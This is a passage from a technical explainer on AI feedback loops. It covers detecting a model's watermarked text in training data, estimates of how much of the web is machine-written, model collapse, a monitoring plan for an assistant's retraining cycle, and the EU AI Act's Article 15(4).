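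Chang and colleagues' own test also uses only replies. It calculates how training on those replies would change a reference model's weights, and removes the changes that text from unmarked models would also cause. It then compares the remaining changes with those caused by text marked with the real key and with each of 999 decoy keys. If the real key gives the closest match, the p-value is 1 in 1,000. The test detected 79 percent of the models with the one-token watermark and 45 percent of those with the three-token one. But with the three-token watermark, it did no better than chance when at most 10 percent of the training text was marked. One assistant's share of a web collection could easily be smaller than that, so outsiders who see only replies would probably miss the loop.

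Further training also weakens the trace. When Sander and colleagues fine-tuned a model again on human-written data, the p-value rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. In one of Chang and colleagues' experiments, their test detected only 3 percent of models after extra fine-tuning on unmarked text, even with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. A test that used the models' weights and the original training text still detected 92 percent.

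Paraphrasing is a bigger problem, because the mark depends on the exact words. *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models* (2025) found that watermark detection was close to chance on paraphrased text. A mark in the meaning may survive paraphrasing better. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes one that remained detectable in a model trained on paraphrased reasoning.

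Companies have begun to watermark text from their AI assistants, partly because the European Union now requires AI providers to mark generated content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), new Claude models use a key instead of an ordinary random number generator to choose among suitable words. The company expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. The mark is sparse in code and factual passages, which allow less choice of words, and it is hard to detect in short texts. Much of the Claude text already on the web predates the watermark, and Claude's key can't identify text from another company's model.

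A developer can use the same key to look for marked pages in its data before training. This gives an earlier warning than testing the finished model, and the developer can remove the pages it finds. If it removes every marked page, the next model will show no trace of the mark, but paraphrased copies can still get through. Taori and Hashimoto (2022) mention in *Data Feedback Loops* that Google researchers watermarked their translation system's output because they were worried about training on it later.

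Searching training data for marked text would miss a loop that runs through scores. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), a model learned a watermark from another model's numerical ratings, without seeing any text that the other model wrote. The watermark appeared in both the form of the model's answers and the way it solved problems. Developers who use one model to grade another could create this kind of loop.

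### Canary strings and classifiers

A canary string is a unique sequence, such as a long random code, planted in a document. If a model can later complete the code from its first few characters, the document was almost certainly in its training data. The chance of guessing 20 random digits is 1 in 10²⁰, so a correct completion is very strong evidence, but only about that one document. Filters can easily remove such codes, and an assistant can't add one to every reply without annoying its users.

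In *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025) make the planted material harder to filter out by writing plausible passages about something that does not exist. They then check whether a model has learned the invented facts. This method may suit a copyright holder who wants to know whether a developer used a collection of documents. It is unsuitable for marking an assistant's output, because the assistant would have to give its users false information.

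Classifiers guess from style whether a machine wrote a text. They need no key and work on pages already online, but they can flag text from any company's model, so a positive result does not show that a developer's own text has returned. They might also mistakenly flag the writing of a person who has picked up an assistant's phrasing. Researchers have to measure a classifier's errors separately for each kind of page, whereas the false-alarm rate of a watermark test follows from the randomness of the key.

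### How much of the web is machine-written

The most thorough estimate of how much of the web contains AI text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They ran one classifier on a sample of 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl collected between 2019 and 2026, and a second on the pages containing English. They estimate that 24 percent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026.

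To measure false alarms, the researchers counted every flagged page from before 2022 as a mistake. Their main classifier, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5 percent of these older pages when they were only in English and 28.5 percent when they mixed English with another language. On test collections, it caught about 72 percent of fully machine-written English texts but only 36 percent of those in other languages. The 24 percent estimate corrects for both false alarms and missed texts.

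| Study | Pages | Share with AI-generated or edited text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published, English, mid-2025 | About 35% |

*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), the source of the last row, sampled new pages from the Internet Archive. New pages contain more machine-written text than the whole web, which includes decades of older writing. The gap between the second and third rows is harder to explain, since both teams used Open Pangram on Common Crawl pages.

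Pew Research Center reports the share of pages flagged, without correcting it. The classifier flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, and agreed with a commercial version on 96 percent of the pages that Pew checked. The usual correction is

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If Pew's version detected 72 percent of machine-written pages, the true share would be (0.10 − 0.01)/(0.72 − 0.01), or about 13 percent. For the true share to be 33 percent, it would have to detect only about 28 percent of them, so missed pages seem unlikely to account for the whole gap. The teams also set different thresholds, and Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with little main text. The disagreement with Pew suggests that the choice of method adds much more uncertainty than is reflected in Visokay and colleagues' 95 percent interval for all languages,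 22.9 to 24.4 percent.

A developer's exposure also depends on which pages it collects. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 11.6 percent of pages on the most widely linked sites contain AI text, compared with 27.5 percent on the least linked. On .edu and .gov sites, the share is about 6 percent.

### Why a trace is not yet damage

A watermark shows that a model's text has returned as training data, but that text may be harmless or even useful. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on unmarked answers from the first model raised the second model's score on a general knowledge test from 28.4 to 33.6. With 5 percent of the answers marked, it scored 34.7. The first model wrote all the training text in both cases, so the comparison shows that the mark itself did little harm, but not whether human-written answers would have been better.

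Dolezal and colleagues looked for harm on the web itself. Pages classified as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were, and similarity was higher in months with more AI text. They found no significant link with factual errors or with a loss of stylistic variety, but they had only about 33 months of data and could have missed a weak link. Other changes over that period could also have contributed to the links they did find.

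Taori and Hashimoto studied when returned text makes a model's bias worse. In their example, a dataset of photographs shows twice as many nurses as doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A model that always gives the most likely label labels everyone a nurse. If people label half of the new photographs and the model labels the other half, the share labelled "nurse" climbs from 67 percent towards 83 percent. A model that gives each label as often as it occurs in the data keeps the share at 67 percent.

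They found the same pattern in generated text. Toxicity and repetition increased over successive rounds of training, but much less when the model sampled words according to their probabilities than when it searched for the most probable text. Assistants can fall between the two when they sample at a temperature below 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, a word that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable.

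Taori and Hashimoto also prove a limit on this amplification. If each round of training shifts the bias by at most δ, and the new data consist of m human examples and k model-written ones, the total shift never exceeds

δ(m + k)/m.

If δ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 2 points when half the new data are human and 10 points when a tenth are.

In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described "model collapse", in which models degenerate after repeated training on generated text. Rare material is especially likely to disappear. If a model uses an expression in one text in 10,000 on average, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the next 10,000 texts it writes will contain it. A successor trained only on texts without the expression could not learn it.

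### How much real data is enough

Mixing in human writing can prevent this decline. Under Hardt's rule, the deviation a model inherits from its predecessor is proportional to the machine-written share of its training set. With unlimited data, even a small share of human writing is therefore eventually enough.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 1 percent of human texts but 5 percent of a model's, and only 5 percent of each training set is human. The next model uses the phrase in 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 5 = 4.8 percent of texts, and the one after that in 4.61 percent. The excess over the human rate starts at 4 points, halves after 14 rounds, and falls below a tenth of its original size after 45. With no human text in the training sets, it would stay at 4 points.

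The human share can shrink over time, as long as it does not shrink too fast. If the share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the deviation still disappears. If the share is 1/4, then 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the deviation remains permanently.

Recovery is much slower when developers keep all their old data. Suppose the first training set is as large as each later addition, and a tenth of every addition is human-written. After ten rounds, about 81 percent of the original deviation remains, compared with 35 percent if each model trains only on new data with the same human share. So even when a loop is stable in theory, a fault can persist in every model a company is likely to release.

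Hardt's calculation also leaves out new errors. With unlimited data, each model copies its training set perfectly, so rare expressions never vanish by chance and training adds no new bias. Taori and Hashimoto's limit allows for such errors. If training adds up to 1 point of bias each time, the limit is 1.1 points when 10 percent of new data is machine-written and 1.5 points when 33 percent is. The disagreement about how much of the web is machine-written therefore matters less than it may seem, at least if people's own writing stays independent of the models. The limit rises to 10 points when 90 percent of new data comes from models, which is more likely in fine-tuning data than in a broad sample of the web.

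## A monitoring plan for a language-model assistant

Developers can run experiments on the fine-tuning part of a feedback loop that would be impossible on the open internet, because they control their fine-tuning data much more closely than anyone controls the web. Suppose an assistant has 20 million weekly users, who each receive about 20 replies a week. Its developer trains a new version every 16 weeks, partly on conversations and ratings from the current one. A monitoring plan has to test whether the assistant's replies change what people write or approve of, and whether those changes alter the next model. The developer needs the results before the next training run begins.

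### Choices worth logging

Stripe's filter could only block a payment or let it through, so the company could easily log the propensity of each action. An assistant's action is a whole reply, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. To estimate from old logs how a new model would have performed, an engineer using inverse propensity weighting would weight each reply by the new model's probability of writing it divided by the old model's. If the new model gives every token in a 200-token reply 1.05 times its old probability, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

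Differences in both directions partly cancel out. Suppose the ratio for each token is equally likely to be 1.05 or 0.95. A log of n replies, each T tokens long, is then only as informative as n/1.0025ᵀ equally weighted replies. That is 61 percent of the log for 200-token replies but 0.7 percent for 2,000-token replies. *VESPO* (2026) points out that the variance of the weights grows exponentially with reply length.

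*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested such weights on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The effective sample size could fall below 1 percent of the log. A clone of the model that wrote the replies should have kept 100 percent, but it kept only 26 percent because the recalculated probabilities were unreliable. Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size above 80 percent, but the estimates still ranked two models correctly only 47 percent of the time. The old model had rarely written the kinds of replies that the new ones typically write. Outside researchers often can't do the calculation at all, because many programming interfaces don't provide the probabilities (*OTROPE*, 2026).

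A developer can avoid this problem by having the new model write fresh replies. When Landesberg and Narayan did this and scored the replies with an AI judge calibrated on a small set of trusted ratings, they ranked 94 percent of pairs correctly. But a judge can't show how real users would react or what they would write next. The developer can learn that by randomizing a few simple choices and logging the probability of each option.

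| Choice | Randomized by | Probabilities | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | User, for the whole cycle | 99% new, 1% old | 1.01, 100 |
| System prompt | Conversation | 90% standard, 5% for each of two alternatives | 1.11, 20 |
| One of two candidate replies | Reply, in 1% of requests | 50% each | 2 |

Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025) use the second kind of choice in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*. They treat the prompt given to the model as the action and log it with the user's request, the resulting text and the user's reaction. The weights become unstable again when there are many prompts to choose from, so the list should be short.

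Choosing at random between two candidate replies, and storing both, helps the developer study ratings. An engineer who later suspects that users reward flattery can find pairs in which only one reply was flattering, then compare ratings from users who saw the flattering reply with ratings from users who saw the other. Because the choice was random, differences between users can't explain the result. The flattering replies might also be longer or more confident, however, so the engineer would have to account for those features too.

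### How the comparison groups become contaminated

The old-version group is 200,000 randomly chosen users who stay on the previous model for 16 weeks. Random assignment by user works as well here as it does for recommenders, but keeping the old version unchanged is harder. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a provider changes how it delivers a model without replacing it, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. The developer therefore has to freeze the old version's weights, system prompt, tools, filters and sampling settings. If it has to fix a security fault, it should make the same change for both groups.

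The people in the group change too. They read text that the new version wrote for others, use it through an employer's account, or leave because the old version seems outdated. The developer should compare everyone it originally assigned, including those who switched, and report how many left each group. It could replace the group after each cycle to limit contamination, but it would then measure only the effect that one version adds. Finding effects that build up over a year requires keeping some people on the same old model for three cycles, and by then that model may be much worse than the current one.

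The second group contains another 200,000 users, who get the new version but whose conversations never enter training. The replies they get still come from models trained on everyone else's conversations, so after one update their messages may be just as affected as anyone else's. Comparing their messages with other users' could show no difference even when the loop is strong. A data-diverted experiment would avoid this problem but would require a second full training run. The group is still useful as a source of recent test conversations that no model has been trained on.

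The third comparison uses human writing from outside the product. Pages archived before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 can't contain its text, but they become less representative as topics and language change. Newly commissioned writing is up to date, but the writers may have picked up an assistant's phrasing or secretly used one. The developer should test models on both and report the results separately.

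### Counting replies and counting training runs

Suppose a word appears in 1 in 10,000 replies from the old version, and the developer wants to detect a rise to 1.5. For rare events, the number of independent replies needed from each version is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (a + b)/(a − b)²,

where a and b are the two rates, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detection. With a = 0.0001 and b = 0.00015, N is 784,000.

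Replies to the same person are not independent. If each user contributes 20 replies with a correlation of 0.05 between them, the required number of replies rises by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, to about 1.5 million from 76,000 users. The old-version group receives 4 million replies a week, so collecting enough takes a few days.

This count can show that the new version uses the word more often, but not that the assistant's own data caused the increase. Training has random elements, such as the order of the examples, so two models trained in the same way can behave differently. Comparing two models therefore gives only two observations for studying the effect of training data, however many replies each model generates.

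In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) describe spending weeks interpreting differences between models they had fine-tuned to reason in Greek. They then retrained one model twice, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random elements of training. The three scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a wider spread than any difference they had been trying to explain. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs for each method, and detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40.

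Some behaviours vary much less. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, even the one with the low score. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports similar differences between tasks. Across five seeds, the standard deviation in accuracy was about 4.3 points on one language task and 0.3 points on another (variances of 18.22 and 0.07). A developer therefore has to measure the variation between runs separately for each behaviour it monitors.

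### Small fine-tunes with and without the assistant's data

Repeating the full training run many times would be too expensive, but a developer can fine-tune a small model repeatedly. The experiment has three arms, with the same tasks and number of examples in each:

- In the human arm, people write all the replies used as examples.
- In the frozen arm, an unchanging copy of the current assistant writes some of them.
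- In the loop arm, the current assistant writes the same share in the first round, and each newly trained model does so in the next.

Each arm has eight runs with different seeds, and each run lasts three rounds. Comparing the frozen arm with the human arm shows the effect of training on the assistant's text. Comparing the loop arm with the frozen arm shows the additional effect of using each model to generate its successor's training data. Eight runs per arm give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between arms of about 1.5 times the standard deviation across runs.

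The frozen arm follows an experiment in *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026), which studied models that update their weights while in use. Each model read some human text, then wrote 105 passages of 1,024 tokens, training on each passage before writing the next. A control model also wrote and read its own passages but discarded the updates. By the end, the smallest model's error on human text had risen by 3.01 nats more than the control's, so it typically assigned the correct next token about a twentieth of the probability it would otherwise have assigned. When a frozen copy wrote the passages instead, more than 98 percent of the harm disappeared in both models tested.

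A single fine-tune on stored conversations resembles the frozen condition, so it could miss nearly all of this kind of harm. Three rounds may also be too few, because in Luo and colleagues' experiment the models that kept their updates and those that discarded them differed little at first. Those models updated far more often than an assistant retrained every 16 weeks, so the effect may differ in size. The loop arm has no real users, so to study ratings the developer would have to score the small models' replies with a reward model trained on current ratings. That reward model would not capture changes in users' tastes.

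Results from small models can also mislead. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that slightly increasing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, reversed which of two versions of a web dataset looked better when used to train a small model. With a very small learning rate, the rankings of 23 datasets by a 125-million-parameter model and a billion-parameter model had a correlation above 0.95.

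Those rankings measured prediction error after pretraining, not verbal habits, and a very small learning rate might not teach a habit. A developer could run the experiment at two learning rates and rely only on effects that appear at both. It could also plant a harmless invented habit in a known share of the examples. If the small models failed to learn it, the developer could not trust a negative result.

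### Testing attitudes as well as words

The developer needs a fixed set of questions to detect whether a model has become more flattering or more willing to give dangerous advice, because counting words won't reveal either change. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows how to measure the precision of such a test. Kaplan compared two samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference, then tested models fine-tuned on medical advice with a known share of harmful examples. The two main sets each had 30 questions in six wordings, and Kaplan treated each set as 30 independent observations rather than 180.

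The test could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. Most of the noise came from the models' variability rather than the AI judge, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge. An average over all the questions would have missed the main changes, which affected only certain attitudes.

In one experiment, a model that reasoned before answering seemed unaffected when three-quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as that share increased. Developers should therefore test both settings, especially if users can choose between them. They also need to compare models trained with different seeds, because Kaplan's comparison of two samples does not measure variation between training runs.

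### An alarm that allows for daily checks

A developer will want to check the new version every day without waiting for a final count. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable because each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared alarm rules on two datasets for monitoring AI judges. In sequences with no real change, a standard test repeated at every observation raised a false alarm 75 percent of the time in one dataset and 67 percent in the other. An "anytime-valid" test, which remains accurate however often the developer checks the results, did so 3 percent of the time and detected between 83 and 100 percent of the real changes.

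One such test works like a series of fair bets. The developer starts with one imaginary dollar and bets that the word's rate has risen from 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 replies. Whenever a reply contains the word, the stake is multiplied by 1.5. Otherwise it is multiplied by about 0.99995. If the rate hasn't changed, the average factor is

0.0001 × 1.5 + 0.9999 × 0.99995 = 1,

so the bet neither gains nor loses on average. The chance that the stake ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20, and the developer can sound the alarm at $20 with a false-alarm risk of no more than 5 percent.

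If the rate has risen to 1.5, reaching $20 takes about 280,000 replies on average. Sampling one reply per user makes the replies closer to independent, and this assistant has enough users to supply them within a day. To monitor 1,000 words with the same overall risk of a false alarm, the developer would raise the threshold for each word to $20,000, which takes about 920,000 replies, only about three times as many.

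These figures assume that the developer already knows the old rate accurately. After an alarm, the developer investigates, sets a new baseline and starts again. As *What Changed?* (2026) explains, the total allowed risk of a false alarm then has to be divided among the monitoring periods. For example, the first period could get half, the second a quarter and the third an eighth.

A news event could also set off the alarm, so the next step is to compare the new version with the old-version group over the same days.

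### Deciding before the next training run

OpenAI traced the goblins too late for GPT-5.5. To avoid this, a developer should set the deadline by the start of training and not by the release date. For a 16-week cycle, the schedule could be:

| Week | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Release the new version to 99% of users and start the alarms |
| 1–4 | Compare messages, ratings and replies between the two versions |
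| 5 | Close the draft training set and search it for the assistant's watermark |
| 5–9 | Run the small fine-tunes |
| 10–11 | Decide, then remove or replace any suspect data and retest |
| 12 | Start training the next version |
| 16 | Release it |

Conversations from after week 5 can't be used until the following cycle, because they haven't been tested in the small fine-tunes. This makes the next model's data at least seven weeks old when training begins. Seegmiller and Preum found that models trained on older prompts did somewhat worse, so the delay is a drawback.

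For the decision rule, the developer should set the largest acceptable change in advance. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.5 mentions per 10,000 replies, and the standard deviation between small training runs is 0.2. With eight runs per arm, the 95 percent confidence interval is the estimated difference plus or minus about 0.21. If the loop arm averages 0.1 more mentions than the human arm, the interval runs from −0.11 to 0.31, which is below the limit, and training can go ahead. If the difference is 0.4, the interval reaches 0.61, which is above the limit, and the developer must change the data or leave out the assistant's text.

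This rule also prevents a weak experiment from counting as reassurance. If the standard deviation were 1, a difference of 0.1 would have an interval from about −0.97 to 1.17, which would fail the test even though the difference would not be statistically significant. If the results are late, the developer should use the last approved dataset.

The rule should also include a check on independent human text. Luo and colleagues used a similar check, testing each update on human text before deciding whether to keep it. This almost eliminated the harm in both models they tested, with final differences of 0.07 and −0.02 nats from the control, and the models could still learn from human writing. Replacing 21 of the 105 generated passages with human ones at regular intervals also helped, leaving only about 7 percent of the harm. When the human passages came in clusters, about 60 percent remained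 even with 33 of them.

### Cost, consent and opt-outs

The plan's main running cost is serving an extra model to 1 percent of users. Generating a second candidate reply for 1 percent of requests adds roughly 1 percent to the cost of writing replies. The small experiment requires 72 fine-tunes, which together cost about 0.7 percent as much as the full training run if each costs a ten-thousandth as much. Human examples could cost more than the computing, especially for specialist subjects.

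People kept on the old version are also worse off if the new one is better. The developer should tell people about the test, let them leave it, and end it early if the new version corrects a serious fault, such as encouraging self-harm. The experiment is weaker if many people leave, but the developer can still compare the groups as originally assigned.

People who opt out of training can't serve as the second comparison group, because they chose their own group. Seegmiller and Preum showed how much groups of users can differ. They sorted WildChat users by when they joined and how heavily they used the service, then trained models on one group's prompts and tested them on another's. Those models lost 88 percent of comparisons with models trained on the group being tested. The developer should therefore choose its comparison group at random from people who allow training, although the results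 will then describe only those people.

Opting out can create a loop. Suppose 10 percent of users dislike flattery, and half of them opt out after a flattering update. Their share of the remaining data falls from 10 to 5.3 percent, so the next model learns more from people who enjoyed the flattery. Comparing opt-out rates between the old and new versions would give an early warning.

The plan also creates a privacy problem, because a detailed log helps engineers trace a loop but could harm users if it leaks. For most users, the developer could keep only the random choices, the model version and counts of selected words, and delete the text after a short period. Nobody could then count a word that had not been selected beforehand. A smaller group could agree to longer storage in exchange for free access, as WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations. These volunteers' conversations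 would help engineers find unfamiliar habits, but engineers could not rely on them to estimate how common those habits are.

Some of these requirements may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the General Data Protection Regulation, but they are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For now, developers have to follow the existing rules, including when they reuse conversations in small experiments.

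### The EU's duty to address feedback loops

The European Union's AI Act mentions feedback loops in Article 15(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence a system's future inputs, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The wording covers loops that change a system's inputs without retraining, such as the one in the search engine's "newsy" classifier.

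The duty in Article 15(4) applies only to high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. High-risk uses include certain systems for hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. A general chatbot does not become high-risk just because it has millions of users, but an assistant intended for choosing job applicants could qualify. AAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* gives the example of a hiring system that disadvantages one group and then retrains on its own outputs. The article doesn't specify whether releasing a separately trained version every few months counts as continuing to learn.

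The duty does not apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July postponed it from August 2, 2026. White & Case gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that some systems already on the market have a further grace period, whose scope the amendment clarified. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes a separate rule for systems intended for public authorities.

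Article 15(4) requires developers to reduce loops but doesn't prescribe a test for detecting them. The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release. One reason, according to the European Commission's *Recital 155* page, is to deal more quickly with risks from systems that keep learning. FPF reports that the Commission still has to publish guidance on monitoring plans. In it, the Commission could ask developers to log model versions and random choices, or to test new data before training on them.

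### What laboratories say they monitor

OpenAI and Cursor have described parts of such a plan. OpenAI tracks how often ChatGPT mentions goblins and gremlins in live replies, and has published a chart of the one-week average for successive models. It also tests for sycophancy, and Cursor checks Composer's edits.

These accounts don't mention keeping a random group of users on an old version through several updates, or repeatedly training models with and without the assistant's own data. Meta's experiment with three weights for heart reactions came closest, but Meta reported only one model at each weight, so the experiment could not show how much results vary between training runs.
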